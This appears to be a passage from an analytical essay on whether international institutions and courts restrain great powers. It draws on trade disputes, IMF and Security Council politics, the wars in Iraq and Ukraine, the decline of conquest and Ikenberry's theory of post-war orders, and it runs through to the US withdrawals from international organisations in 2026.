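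The Tax Policy Center's *Uncertainty Likely To Continue After New Section 301 Tariffs* estimates that the new Section 301 tariffs will raise $581 billion over the budget period, about half of what the emergency tariffs would have raised. But the administration has kept adding tariffs. In July it announced a 50 percent tariff on about $20 billion a year of Canadian goods, which lawyers expected to cover even products that qualify for preferential treatment under the North American trade agreement, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *Trump Administration Imposes New Section 301 Tariffs on 60 Trading Partners* (2026).

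Brazil, which faced a duty of 25 percent on top of the 12.5 percent, asked the WTO for a panel on 24 November 2026. The United States blocked the request, which WTO rules allow it to do once. Brazil can get its panel by asking again, but if it wins, the United States can block the ruling from taking effect by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case.

### Why a domestic court could act

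American officials obey the Supreme Court by long habit, even though it has no army, like the WTO, and refusing would have set off a crisis at home. Its judges also don't need the president's agreement to hear a case. An importer such as Learning Resources, a toy company that was one of the plaintiffs, could bring the complaint itself, whereas at the WTO it would have had to persuade a foreign government to do so. The tariff refunds also compensated for past harm, which WTO rulings normally don't do.

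The court decided only that Congress had not given the president the power to impose these tariffs, and it did not enforce trade treaties. *A Legal Analysis of the Supreme Court's Tariff Ruling* (Padfield, 2026) quotes the majority as claiming "no special competence in matters of economics or foreign affairs". If Congress passed a law imposing the same tariffs, they would break the same promises to other countries, and this ruling would not block them.

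The case therefore supports the institutionalist argument that courts inside a powerful state can restrain it in ways that foreigners can't. But it also exposes a gap in the argument, because those courts can enforce a treaty only if the state allows it, and the United States did not. When Congress approved the WTO agreements in 1994, it barred everyone except the federal government from suing under them, much as Britain had kept the European Convention on Human Rights out of its courts. The courts struck down the tariffs because of a dispute about the separation of powers. Other countries benefited by luck, and they could not expect the same from a great power whose judges answer to its leaders.

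### Lending and informal control

A strong state can also get its way without breaking a rule or disabling a court, if it can influence how officials apply the rules. In *Controlling Institutions*, a book on the IMF, the WTO and the European Union, Randall Stone (2011) argues that international organisations run on two sets of rules. Formal rules, such as voting procedures, give weaker members a real say in ordinary business, while informal rules let the leading state take over when its urgent interests are at stake. Leading states accept less formal power than their weight would justify in exchange for this privilege, and weaker states tolerate it because the organisation would be worth much less without its strongest member.

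An invented example shows why the leading state would hold back most of the time. Suppose that overriding the normal procedure costs it 5 in lost trust. In an ordinary year it would gain 2 by doing so, and in an emergency it would gain 20, so it interferes only in emergencies. The other members gain 3 from every ordinary year and lose 10 in every emergency. With one emergency in ten years they come out ahead by

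$$9 \times 3 - 1 \times 10 = 17,$$

and they stay. With three emergencies they would lose 9 overall, and they would do better to leave. The leading state can keep its privilege only if it uses it sparingly.

In Stone's theory, the rules constrain the leading state except when the stakes are highest. In ordinary years, the state would gain 2 by interfering but lose an extra $p$ of 5, so the rules stop it. The theory also explains why other countries might look for alternatives when interference becomes routine, as some WTO members did by setting up their own arbitration.

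The IMF lends to governments that are running out of foreign currency and attaches conditions, such as budget cuts. The United States has about 16.5 percent of the votes, enough to block changes to the Fund's founding treaty, which need 85 percent, but far too few to approve a loan on its own. Yet in early 1995, when Mexico was close to default and Congress would not approve a rescue, the Clinton administration got the Fund to raise its planned loan from $7.8 billion to $17.8 billion. The total was almost seven times Mexico's *quota*, its financial stake in the Fund, and by far the largest loan the IMF had made. Several European directors abstained because they were annoyed at the short notice, but the loan still went through.

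The Mexican case alone proves little, because the country's economic collapse might have spread to others and the Fund's staff may have favoured a large loan anyway. A better test would use something that makes a country more useful to the United States without changing its economy. Temporary membership of the UN Security Council comes close, because members serve two years and can't stand for immediate re-election.

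*How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, by Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker (2006), compared the aid that countries received on and off the UN Security Council. American aid to a country rose by 59 percent while it held a seat, and UN aid rose by 8 percent. For a typical developing country, this meant an extra $16 million a year from the United States and $1 million from the UN. In years when the Council dealt with major events, identified from coverage in the *New York Times*, the increases were $45 million and $8 million. The UN's increase came mostly through its children's fund, UNICEF, which has always had an American head.

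Aid rose around the time a country was elected to a seat and fell back soon after its term ended. Governments that win seats may differ from those that don't, including by being on better terms with Washington. But members must leave after two years, so a change in their friendship with the United States can't easily explain the fall. The larger payments in important years also suggest that the United States was paying for votes, although a seat might have just given poor countries more chances to ask for money.

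The same pattern appears in lending. *Politics and IMF Conditionality* (Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and James Vreeland, 2015) examined up to 314 IMF loan programmes with 101 countries between 1992 and 2008. Temporary members of the Security Council received about 30 percent fewer conditions than other borrowers. No voting rule at the Fund provides for this, so it is good evidence for the kind of informal influence Stone describes, though his theory predicts it mainly in emergencies.

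These studies are usually, and rightly, read as evidence of how powerful states get around rules. But the United States would have no reason to pay for votes if it could ignore them. A Security Council resolution needs nine votes, which the veto can't supply, so the United States has to bargain with countries it could otherwise overlook. The amount it paid was small even in the important years.

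## Have courts and the Security Council restrained great powers' use of force?

The UN Charter permits states to use force only in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authorisation. A state that wants to fight for any other reason can seek the Council's approval, claim self-defence anyway, or openly break the law. A great power needs other countries' votes to get that approval, but it can start a war with its own army. International courts may later rule that it acted illegally, but they depend on governments to carry out their rulings.

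### Two rulings that great powers rejected

As part of a campaign against Nicaragua's left-wing government, the CIA armed rebels known as the contras and, in early 1984, mined the country's harbours. On 9 April Nicaragua sued the United States at the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states. Three days earlier, the United States had tried to withdraw its consent to the court's jurisdiction over disputes in Central America. In May the court ordered the United States to stop blocking the ports, and in November it ruled that it could hear the case. The United States then withdrew from the proceedings and, in October 1985, cancelled its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction.

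In its final judgment, in June 1986, the International Court of Justice found that the United States had used force illegally and owed Nicaragua reparations. The United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply, and Congress approved another $100 million for the contras that year. In 1991 a new Nicaraguan government, which wanted American aid, dropped the claim, and the United States never paid.

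The mining stopped, but the court deserves little of the credit. American officials said it had ended before the court's order, and the Senate condemned it by 84 votes to 12 the day after Nicaragua sued. Several senators were angry mainly because the CIA had not properly told them about the mining. The lawsuit may have helped the policy's opponents at home, but the clearest sign that the court mattered is how hard American officials tried to avoid it. They expected a ruling to hurt them and limited the damage by withdrawing, as the weaker realist claim predicts.

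China could not stop the case that the Philippines brought against it in 2013 by refusing to take part, because the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which both countries had joined, lets arbitrators proceed without one of the parties. China claims rights over most of the South China Sea, inside a boundary that its maps show as nine dashes. In July 2016 the arbitrators ruled that China had no legal basis for claiming historic rights to resources there beyond what the convention allows. They also found that Mischief Reef, where China had built an artificial island with a runway, lay in a zone whose resources belong to the Philippines. They did not decide who owns the sea's disputed islands. China called the award "null and void" and kept the base.

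China's coast guard has continued to confront Philippine boats. In June 2024 Chinese crews rammed and boarded boats resupplying a Philippine outpost at Second Thomas Shoal, and a Filipino sailor lost a thumb. In September 2025 China declared a nature reserve at Scarborough Shoal, although the arbitrators had ruled that it could not shut Filipinos out of their traditional fishing grounds there.

China did let Filipinos fish at Scarborough again in late 2016, but this came after a new Philippine president, Rodrigo Duterte, had played down the award and visited Beijing, so he may have used the ruling mostly to bargain with China. China also had not built an island at the shoal by the time it declared the reserve. The law may explain that restraint, but fear of the American navy explains it at least as well, since American officials had warned against building there even before the award. The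 award probably made China's conduct slightly more damaging to its own interests, because it gave other governments a legal reason to side with the Philippines.

### Why a strong state asks for permission

Great powers often seek the Security Council's approval for using force, which is odd if rulings against them have such small consequences. Alexander Thompson reports in *Coercion Through IOs* (2006) that the Council passed more than two hundred resolutions under its enforcement powers between 1990 and 2004, compared with seven during the Cold War. The United States rarely needed the military help, and the political scientists Erik Voeten and Thompson offer other explanations for why it sought approval.

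Voeten's article "Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action" (2001) treats the Council as a place where members bargain under the threat that the strongest of them will act without it. Suppose, for example, that policy towards a dictator ranges from 0 (leaving him alone) to 10 (invading and occupying his country). The United States most prefers 8 and Russia 0, and each loses one point for every step between its preferred policy and the outcome. If the United States could act only through the Council, Russia would veto anything above 0.

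Now suppose the United States can carry out its favourite policy alone, at a cost of 3 in money and foreign anger. A Council resolution for a policy $x$ would spare it that cost, so it prefers the resolution when

$$8 - x < 3, \quad \text{or} \quad x > 5.$$

Russia prefers any $x$ below 8 to the United States acting alone at 8. Both are therefore better off with a resolution between 5 and 8, and Russia may let one pass even though it dislikes every policy in that range. The Council has then moved American policy by up to three steps. If the United States lost only 1 by acting alone, Russia could move the policy by one step at most. A strong state's outside option limits what the Council can get from it, just as it limited the power of retaliation in trade.

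Good Authority's *All this has happened before … and it will happen again* (2013) applied the theory to Syria. After the United States threatened air strikes over Syria's use of chemical weapons, Russia agreed to a plan to remove those weapons from its ally, and the two governments were to take the plan to the Council. Russia had protected Syria in the Council before, so the US threat to act outside it plausibly helped the Council reach agreement.

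The bargain depends on acting alone having serious drawbacks. Thompson argues that these arise because foreign leaders don't know whether a great power that attacks a small country has limited aims or wants to dominate the region. If it accepts delay, restrictions and scrutiny from the Council, they have some evidence that its aims are limited, because a state with larger ambitions would be less willing to do so.

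Foreign publics know much less than their leaders and have little reason to study the matter, so they use the Council's verdict as a shortcut. The verdict is informative because the members disagree about many things. A group of close allies would probably have approved the war anyway, so outsiders learn little from their support. On this theory, the Council's approval is valuable because the Council can refuse to give it.

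### Iraq, 1990 to 1991

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, and four days later the Security Council imposed a trade embargo. American and British warships could have enforced it at once, but they let ships through for weeks while the United States sought a resolution permitting the navies to stop them. The Soviet Union delayed that resolution by at least ten days. The Americans wanted wording that allowed "minimum use of force", which could have meant almost anything, but China, France and the Soviet Union made them accept narrower language tied to the specific circumstances.

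The decision to go to war took longer. On 29 November the Council authorised states to use "all necessary means" if Iraq did not withdraw by 15 January. The Soviet Union had asked for a deadline of 31 January and the United States wanted an earlier one, so they settled on the French compromise date. The wait gave Iraqi soldiers more time to dig in, and President George H. W. Bush worried that Americans would die as a result. Some of the wait was unavoidable because the army needed months to move its equipment, but Thompson estimates that it lasted weeks longer than the military needed.

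In return, the United States got broad support. By November, Canada, the Soviet Union and every European and Arab member of the emerging coalition except Britain had said they would back an attack only if the Council approved it. President François Mitterrand believed that the right of self-defence already made the war legal, but told the American secretary of state that "Fifty-five million French people are not international lawyers". Almost forty countries contributed personnel, and foreign governments paid the United States $54 billion towards the war's estimated cost of $61 billion.

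Much of the $54 billion that other countries contributed to the Gulf War is weak evidence of the Security Council's influence. About $37 billion came from Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates. Iraq had occupied Kuwait and threatened the other two, so all three would probably have paid without a resolution. Japan and Germany gave another $16.5 billion. Their constitutions and public opinion made it hard to support a war, and their governments justified the money as a contribution to a UN effort. Their $16.5 billion is therefore a better estimate of how much money the Council's approval brought in.

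The UN mandate's largest effect may have been to limit the aims of the 1991 Gulf War. American forces liberated Kuwait and stopped, leaving Saddam Hussein in power, although polls before the war had shown that Americans wanted him removed. Bush later wrote, "I firmly believed we should not march into Baghdad", and explained that the UN resolutions covered only Kuwait. He had other reasons to stop, including the burden of an occupation and the risk of leaving a power vacuum beside Iran, and his account also reflects well on him. But he had won support partly by limiting the war's aims, and going beyond them would have put that support at risk, so the mandate probably had some influence on his decision.

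Both theories fit this case. Voeten's logic explains why the Soviet Union accepted a war against a former ally, and Thompson's explains why Washington put up with the delays. But the United States won votes partly with concessions and payments, which weakens Thompson's account. After Yemen voted against the war, an American diplomat told its ambassador that this would be the most expensive vote he ever cast, and Washington cut off its aid. A member's vote for a resolution is weaker evidence of whether the war is a good idea if the member was paid for it. The delays and limits on American aims still carried information, because the payments did not remove them.

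### Iraq, 2003

In 2003 the United States failed to get Security Council approval to invade Iraq and invaded anyway. The Council had agreed unanimously in November 2002 to give Iraq a final chance to cooperate with weapons inspectors. The United States, Britain and Spain then sought a second resolution to clear the way for war. They could not get the nine votes they needed, and France said it would veto the resolution in any case. The three sponsors withdrew it on 17 March, and the invasion began three days later.

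The Council did not stop the invasion of Iraq. It may have delayed it by some weeks, though the army was still assembling during those months. It did make the war harder to fight, most visibly in Turkey, whose parliament refused on 1 March to let American troops invade northern Iraq from its territory. The motion to allow them in won by 264 votes to 250, but abstentions left it just short of the majority it needed. A Turkish diplomat told Thompson that a UN resolution would have swayed public opinion enough to allow such help, and this may well be right, given how close the vote was.

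Foreign publics were also much more hostile to intervention than in 1990. About 70 percent of Western Europeans supported it then, compared with 19 percent of Europeans in a January 2003 poll. The comparison exaggerates the Council's effect, because Iraq had just invaded a neighbour in 1990 but not in 2003. Answers to different questions about the 2003 war are better evidence. Supporters of an American intervention without UN approval outnumbered opponents in only one of thirty European countries. When pollsters asked whether the respondents' own country should take part in a war that the Council had approved, supporters outnumbered opponents in fifteen, even though taking part was a bigger commitment.

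These answers fit Thompson's theory that people treat the Council as a source of information, but they could also mean that people think Council approval makes a war right. Thompson tried to separate the two explanations by reading 325 pages of Council speeches from 1990. He found only one speech that approvingly called the Council or its resolutions legitimate, while many speakers stressed that the Council represented the whole world. This is thin evidence, because a speaker who says the whole world has agreed may be claiming legitimacy without using the word.

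No group of allies reimbursed the United States for the 2003 Iraq war, which eventually cost it more than $800 billion. Most of that money went to a long occupation, so the lack of a Security Council resolution can explain only part of the cost. Governments that might have sent peacekeepers or paid for reconstruction had less reason to do so after the United States had ignored them.

The second Iraq war fits poorly with the simple version of Voeten's argument. The United States was clearly ready to act alone, so the other members should have traded their approval for a more moderate policy. But there was no obvious compromise between leaving Saddam in power and overthrowing him, and a member that expected an invasion whatever it did would gain nothing by approving it. In terms of the example, the United States insisted on an 8, and Russia had no reason to vote for a policy it would get anyway.

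### Ukraine and the price of breaking the law

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022 and vetoed the Council's response the next day. The General Assembly condemned the invasion by 141 votes to 5, with 35 abstentions. On 16 March the International Court of Justice voted 13 to 2 to order Russia to suspend its military operations. Russia kept fighting, and in September it announced that it had annexed four more Ukrainian regions.

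No institution stopped this war, but Russia faced far harsher consequences than the United States did in 2003. Acting on their own authority, Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's foreign reserves, restricted its trade and armed Ukraine. It is unclear how much Russia's breach of the Charter motivated them, since many had strong reasons of their own to fear a Russian victory. India and China, which abstained in the Assembly, bought more Russian oil.

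The invasions of Iraq in 2003 and Ukraine in 2022 both broke the UN Charter's ban on the use of force. Western governments froze Russian assets over Ukraine, but no government froze American assets over Iraq. Power explains part of the difference, because few countries could cut themselves off from the American financial system without badly damaging their own economies. But Russia, unlike the United States, was also trying to take territory, and states may punish a violation more severely when they expect others to follow.

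Courts have had at least one small effect on Russia's conduct. The International Criminal Court's March 2023 arrest warrant for President Vladimir Putin did nothing to stop the war in Ukraine, but it led him to stay away from a summit that August in South Africa, a member of the court that would have been obliged to arrest him. The following year he visited Mongolia, also a member, and its government did not arrest him.

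### Venezuela and Iran in 2026

On 3 January 2026, American forces bombed targets in Caracas, captured President Nicolás Maduro and flew him to New York to face drug charges. The raid involved more than 150 aircraft, and Venezuelan officials initially reported at least 80 deaths, according to Security Council Report's *Venezuela* (2026). President Trump said that the United States would "run" the country until a transition. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said he was deeply concerned that the operation had not respected international law (*Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council*, 2026).

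*Maduro seized, norms tested* (Mishra, 2026) reported that the American ambassador told the Council two days later that this was a law-enforcement operation, not a war, and cited the capture of Panama's Manuel Noriega as a precedent. In 1989, three permanent members had to veto a resolution on Panama to protect the United States, and the General Assembly then adopted a similar text by 75 votes to 20, with 40 abstentions. By contrast, the Council's meeting of 5 January 2026 was a briefing at which governments gave speeches.

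The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. allies and adversaries use U.N. meeting to critique Venezuela intervention* (2026) described allies as joining adversaries in voicing opposition, but Mishra shows how mild the allies' opposition was. Denmark and France agreed that governments should fight organised crime, but said they should do it lawfully. Russia and China called the raid armed aggression, while Argentina and Paraguay welcomed it. The U.N. did not stop the raid and seems to have added very little to its consequences for the United States. The United States felt the need to give a legal excuse, which may have favoured a quick raid over a long occupation. But a quick raid was also cheaper and safer, so the choice can't be credited much to the law.

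On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran, which then struck American bases in the Gulf region. The Security Council's first resolution on the war, adopted on 11 March, condemned Iran's attacks on its Arab neighbours but did not mention the American and Israeli strikes. It passed by 13 votes to 0, with Russia and China abstaining, PBS reported. More than 85 countries had co-sponsored it by then, according to Security Council Report's *The Middle East Crisis* (2026). Iran's ambassador called the resolution a "blatant misuse" of the Council, Middle East Eye reported.

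Iran's neighbours had a real complaint, since Iranian missiles were landing on countries that had not attacked Iran. But the Council discouraged the weaker side's retaliation and took no action against the stronger side's attack. In the notation used earlier, $p$ was positive for Iran and may have been slightly negative for the United States. In April Russia and China vetoed a weakened text on reopening the Strait of Hormuz, so the Council did not give Iran's opponents everything they wanted. Washington and Tehran later reached a peace deal, but fighting broke out again, and members used another emergency session to urge both sides to carry out the deal, according to the United Nations' *Implement Peace Deal Now, Speakers Urge, as Security Council Meets*. Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) lists resolutions to end the war among those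 that vetoes have defeated in recent years.

Voeten's model may explain why the Council had so little influence in both cases. The United States judged that it would lose little by acting without approval, so the other members had no leverage. They would gain leverage if the United States stood to lose more by acting alone. Manulak (2026) argues in *The United Nations Was Built for a Multipolar World* that a world with several great powers may help the UN overcome structural barriers to collective security. Rivals that can impose serious consequences for unilateral action would make the Council's approval more valuable, but they would also have more disputes over which to use their vetoes.

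### Did the ban on conquest work?

Cases like these are a biased sample, because wars that the law prevented leave no record. Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro tried to avoid this bias in *The Internationalists* (2017) by counting conquests over two centuries. They argue that before 1928, international law treated war as a legitimate way to settle disputes, and a state that won territory by force became its lawful owner. Governments renounced war as an instrument of policy in the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, and the UN Charter later turned this into a ban on force.

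From 1816 to 1928, states conquered territory about once every ten months and took an average of about 295,000 square kilometres a year. After 1948, they did so about once every four years, and the yearly average fell to roughly 15,000 square kilometres. Because the number of states grew over this period, the risk to each state is a better measure. A state's chance of losing territory to conquest in a given year fell from 1.33 percent, or about once in 75 years, to 0.17 percent, or about once in 590 years.

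Mark Zacher had found a similar change in "The Territorial Integrity Norm" (2001) by looking at the results of wars. About 80 percent of wars over territory between 1648 and 1945 ended with some of it changing hands, compared with about 30 percent between 1946 and 2000. He found no major case of a state successfully taking territory by war after 1976.

The timing of this change does not clearly tie it to the treaty. States went on conquering territory about once a year in the two decades after 1928, including the Japanese seizure of Manchuria and most of Hitler's early gains. Hathaway and Shapiro reply that the victors of the Second World War used the pact as the cutoff, giving back most of the land that states had taken since 1928 while leaving older conquests alone. The Soviet Union was a large exception, since it kept the Baltic states and eastern Poland. The United States refused for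 half a century to recognise the Soviet annexation of the Baltic states, which became independent again in 1991.

Refusing to recognize a conquest makes the land less valuable to the conqueror, even though it does not drive out the army. Foreign companies hesitate to invest where they may not get valid title, and banks and airlines stay away. In the notation used earlier, the rule works partly by lowering $b$.

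### Nuclear weapons, American power and small islands

Conquest may have declined for reasons that have little to do with law. Nuclear weapons made war between great powers far more dangerous. American and Soviet alliances protected many smaller states. Nationalism made occupied peoples harder to govern, and factories and trade replaced farmland as the main source of wealth.

Nuclear weapons explain stable borders well in Western Europe but poorly in Africa, where borders hardly moved after independence although almost no government had such weapons. African armies were often too weak to conquer much, but they were sometimes strong enough to overthrow a neighbour's government. Uganda's president Idi Amin invaded Tanzania in 1978 and announced that he had annexed part of it. Tanzania drove his army out and captured his capital, but took no land. Nuclear weapons can also help an invader, as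 in Ukraine, where Russia's arsenal discouraged NATO from sending troops to stop the invasion.

The United States' record on conquest is open to a different objection, which is that states may accept rules they would have followed anyway. Tanisha Fazal (2022), in *The Return of Conquest?*, credits the post-war decline in conquest to the norm against taking territory. She notes that even when the United States invaded Afghanistan and Iraq, it overthrew their governments but left their borders intact. But she also observes that by the time Woodrow Wilson promoted the norm, the United States had finished expanding across the continent and no longer had clear ambitions for more land. The norm therefore did not require it to give up anything it clearly wanted. It may still have restrained other states, since American power stood behind it. Trump's promises to annex Greenland and take back the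 Panama Canal are thus a harder test of whether the norm restrains the United States than anything in the preceding decades.

Dan Altman's *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020) is the most important correction to the optimistic history. It presents more complete data on attempts at conquest, including small ones that earlier researchers had missed. Attempts to conquer whole states became rare after 1945, but attempts to take parts of them remained far more common than scholars had thought. Before 1945, governments that wanted land often started a war and then occupied a large area. After 1945, they tended to seize a small area first and hope that the victim would not think it worth a war.

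Altman's finding weakens the claim that states came to regard conquest as unthinkable. It fits better with a rule that penalizes larger seizures more heavily. Annexing a country provokes an international response, while taking an uninhabited reef may provoke only a protest. China has followed this pattern in the South China Sea, advancing one reef or shoal at a time.

The small seizures also count against the idea that conquest declined because land lost its value. If that were the main reason, governments should have lost interest first in places that were worth almost nothing. In *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, Altman and Lee (2022) found that the material or ethnic value of disputed land largely fails to explain the attempts at conquest since 1945. They argue that people often seize territory to be seen doing so, and trace many cases to officers hoping to advance their careers. A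 rule that reduces the benefits of owning land would do little to deter an officer who wants a promotion.

Russia's war in Ukraine broke with the pattern of small seizures because it began as an attempt to capture an entire country. RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025) warns that other powers may be more tempted to try the same if Russia keeps some of the land, particularly if governments recognise the transfer. Recognition matters because withholding it is one of the few penalties for conquest that even a country with no army can impose.

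## Why would a dominant state bind itself, and does the binding hold when it wants out?

The United States helped write many of the rules that it has since broken or disabled. In 1945 the great powers of Europe were exhausted, and Washington could have dictated terms to almost anyone. Yet between 1944 and 1951 it led the founding of the IMF, the World Bank, the United Nations, NATO and several alliances in Asia. In *After Victory*, Ikenberry (2000) asks why a state at the height of its power would accept institutions that also limited what it could do, and why weaker states would tie themselves to a country that could so easily dominate them.

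### The bargain after a war

A state that wins a major war gains what Ikenberry calls a windfall of power. It can dominate the other states, abandon them, or try to turn its lead into a lasting order that they accept. The last option appeals to a state that expects its lead to shrink, because rules written at its peak may keep favouring it afterwards. But weaker states fear that the leader will dominate or abandon them whatever it signs, so it offers limits on its own power to win them over.

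An invented example shows how both sides could gain from rules. The leader and the other states have 100 units to divide in each of two periods. Without rules, they waste 20 of the 100 because the leader has to coerce the others, who resist. The leader is strong in the first period and weaker in the second.

| | Leader, first period | Others, first period | Leader, second period | Others, second period |
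|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 60 | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Rules | 55 | 45 | 55 | 45 |

Under the rules, the leader loses 5 in the first period and gains 25 in the second, while the others gain 25 and then lose 5. So the others should sign, and the leader should too if it values the second period at least a fifth as much as the first.

Both sides may have a reason to leave the order. The other states could gain 5 by leaving in the second period, and a leading state that foresees this has less reason to sign. The leading state may also elect a government that cares only about the present, and that government could gain 5 by leaving in the first period. The order therefore needs an *exit cost*, a loss from leaving or breaking the agreement, of more than 5 for both sides. If the new government believed it could get 80 on its own, the exit cost would have to be more than 25.

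Ikenberry expects such an order to hold partly because it lowers the *returns to power*, or what a state can gain from a temporary advantage. He compares the order to a constitution, under which a party that loses an election keeps its rights and can run again, so it has little reason to fight the result. Likewise, a weaker state can accept another's lead if it knows its losses will be limited and temporary.

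Ikenberry also expects leaving to become harder over time, as governments build their plans around the institutions and alternatives become more difficult to organise. Keohane concentrates instead on information and cheating. Ikenberry thought relations among the rich democracies were so deep that the cheating Keohane worried about either could not happen or would not matter much. The American tariffs of 2025, which fell on allies as well as rivals, are hard to reconcile with that view.

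Finally, he thinks democracies make more believable promises, because foreign governments can follow a democracy's debates and lobby its officials. He calls these "voice opportunities".

### The settlements of 1815, 1919 and 1945

Ikenberry predicts that states will bind themselves most when the leading state is far ahead and the states involved are democracies. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was ahead but had few democratic partners. A proposed general guarantee of security failed, mainly because the governments could not make binding commitments. Russia's policy, for instance, depended on Tsar Alexander's personal and rather eccentric views.

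In 1919 the main Western powers were democracies, and European leaders wanted an American security commitment. Ikenberry thinks an agreement was within reach, and he blames its failure on conflicts of interest among the allies, Woodrow Wilson's stubborn ideas about law, and the clumsy use of American power. In 1945 America's lead in power was much larger, the Europeans were keener on an agreement, and the institutions were created.

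Three cases are not many for a theory with two causes, and the case that fits best, 1945, had both causes in their strongest form. Ikenberry also explains the failure of 1919 by a leader's mistakes, which makes it hard to say what result would have counted against the theory. He admits that in the 1945 case the Soviet threat gave the allies a separate reason to cooperate. He therefore relies heavily on the 1990s, when the threat had gone and NATO and the other Western institutions carried on.

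### Did the institutions do the binding?

Schweller (2001), in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praised the book but doubted its central idea, that institutions such as NATO and the WTO effectively limit the power of the leading state. He argued that institutions are either tools of strong states that can bind only the weak, or independent but too feeble to bind anyone powerful.

Schweller had another explanation for why America's allies did not unite against it after the Cold War. He thought they trusted it because it had little history of greedy expansion and shared their goals. On this view, the institutions lasted because the democracies were already at peace, and did not help cause that peace.

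The dilemma about independence is less damaging than it looks. A rule can bind a strong state without an independent organisation behind it, as the repeated tariff game showed, if other states will penalise violations. This can hold even when the strong state helped to write the rule. Schweller's rival explanation is more troubling because it attributes the allies' good relations to selection.

The political scientist Henry Nau raised a similar problem the next year in an exchange of letters (Jervis, Nau and Schweller, *Institutionalized Disagreement*). Ikenberry says that the gap in power and the presence of democracies determine whether a leading state binds itself. Nau replied that, if so, those two conditions are the main causes of the order, not the binding institutions.

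Robert Jervis conceded in the same exchange that institutions are too weak to stop a major power once its leaders have decided to break the rules. He thought they worked earlier and more slowly, by shaping habits, creating supporters inside governments and affecting which tools a leader has available. His best example is Germany, a follower rather than the dominant state, which has no nuclear weapons today largely because NATO met many of West Germany's needs for security and status decades ago. He also said that America's power and insularity let it resist much of this influence.

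Schweller answered that since the Cold War the United States, though supposedly bound by its institutions, had enlarged NATO and sent troops to Haiti, Somalia, the Persian Gulf and two wars in the Balkans. These actions show that it was very active, but not whether it would have done more without those institutions. Several of the operations had Security Council approval or NATO support.

### What does a sole superpower pay for ignoring the rules?

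Penalties for leaving can keep a dominant state in an institution only if someone imposes them. In *International Relations Theory and the Case against Unilateralism*, Brooks and Wohlforth (2005) examined who might impose them on the United States, which had invaded Iraq two years earlier without the Security Council's approval, and found the usual answers unconvincing.

One answer was that a dominant state binds itself to keep other powers from forming an alliance against it. Brooks and Wohlforth thought such an alliance very unlikely. The United States is an ocean away from the other major powers, which have more reason to worry about one another. Past alliances had tried to stop a state from becoming dominant, but this one would have to bring down a state that already was. Nuclear weapons also made the major powers less afraid of invasion.

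Other scholars claimed that states practiced *soft balancing*, obstructing a leader through diplomacy and limited cooperation. Brooks and Wohlforth examined the four main examples and found other motives for three of them. Russia sold nuclear technology to Iran for money and worked with China and India for profit and regional security, while European governments wanted their own forces for crises like those in the Balkans. Only the opposition to the Iraq war might have been a response to American unilateralism, and even then Germany's chancellor had said he would oppose the invasion whether or not the Council approved it.

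Institutionalists often assume that a state has one reputation, so breaking a promise on any subject makes all its promises less believable. George Downs and Michael Jones argued that states have separate reputations for separate subjects. A country that breaks an environmental treaty may still be a trusted trading partner.

This would weaken one of the main ways in which rules without an enforcer are supposed to work. In the earlier tariff game, a strong state needed a $\delta$ of at least 0.8 to keep its promise, and a loss of 1 a year through damaged reputation brought this down to 0.57. If only a fifth of the damage spreads beyond the broken agreement, the threshold becomes

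$$\frac{5-3}{5-2.3} \approx 0.74,$$

so the strong state has nearly as much reason to cheat as it had before.

Brooks and Wohlforth distinguish between the harm a bad policy does and the harm of pursuing it alone, and they claim only that scholars had not shown the second to be large. They concede that existing research can't settle how much bargaining power the United States has, since some case studies found that acting alone hurt it badly and others found the opposite. Their argument therefore doesn't prove that a superpower can leave institutions without consequences.

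Brooks and Wohlforth's argument also depends on there being only one superpower. Their book *World Out of Balance* gave the United States about twenty years to reshape the international system. China has since become strong enough to hurt the United States, as its limits on rare earth exports showed in 2025. But China was retaliating against US tariffs, and would probably have done so whatever procedure had produced them. In Brooks and Wohlforth's terms, the harm came from a policy, so it is little evidence of how much a state suffers for ignoring an institution.

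### Ikenberry's reply

*Reflections on After Victory* (2019) considers how Ikenberry's theory stands up to the Iraq war, the rise of China and what he calls the Trump administration's "radical assault" on the post-war order. In an earlier essay, written during Trump's first term, Ikenberry observed that orders built by great powers have usually ended "in murder, not suicide", whereas now the most powerful state was sabotaging an order it had built. Deudney and Ikenberry nonetheless called that order resilient in *Liberal World*.

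Ikenberry gave a fuller defence in a February 2026 interview with Maben (2026), *John Ikenberry on whether the Liberal International Order can Survive Trump 2.0*. He thought a collapse was more likely than he had in 2018. But he called institutions "very hard to kill" and expected most of them to survive an American departure, with less money or more Chinese influence, until a later administration rejoined. Canada, Japan, the Europeans and others had their own reasons to keep them going.

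This may well be right, but it defends a different claim. *After Victory* said that institutions would restrain the leading state, while Ikenberry says in the interview that they will outlive its support, which they could do without restraining it. He does mention one restraint: the United States can't formally leave NATO without Congress. But Congress passed that law in 2023 because it feared that a president might try to leave, so the restraint comes more from American politics than from the alliance.

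Ikenberry concedes that polarised countries find it harder to make international commitments. Foreign governments have seen Trump return to office, and Ikenberry expects them to keep worrying that an "America First" president will follow any successor who rejoins international institutions. This weakens the part of the theory that relies on democracy. Elections and open debate reassure foreigners when the main parties agree on foreign policy, but when the parties disagree about whether to belong to institutions at all, they also reveal that a commitment may last only four years.

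### Leaving

The second Trump administration has tested exit costs more thoroughly than any American government before it. In January 2026 the president ordered withdrawals from 66 organisations that the White House said no longer served American interests, according to the Chinese news site 环球网 (Huanqiu, 2026). GZERO Media's *Can the UN survive what comes next?* (2026) counts 31 UN entities among them; the other 35 are outside the UN. Fewer memberships ended than the total suggests, because a UN member can't resign from a UN office or programme. For many of the 31, the order meant ending payments and staying away from meetings.

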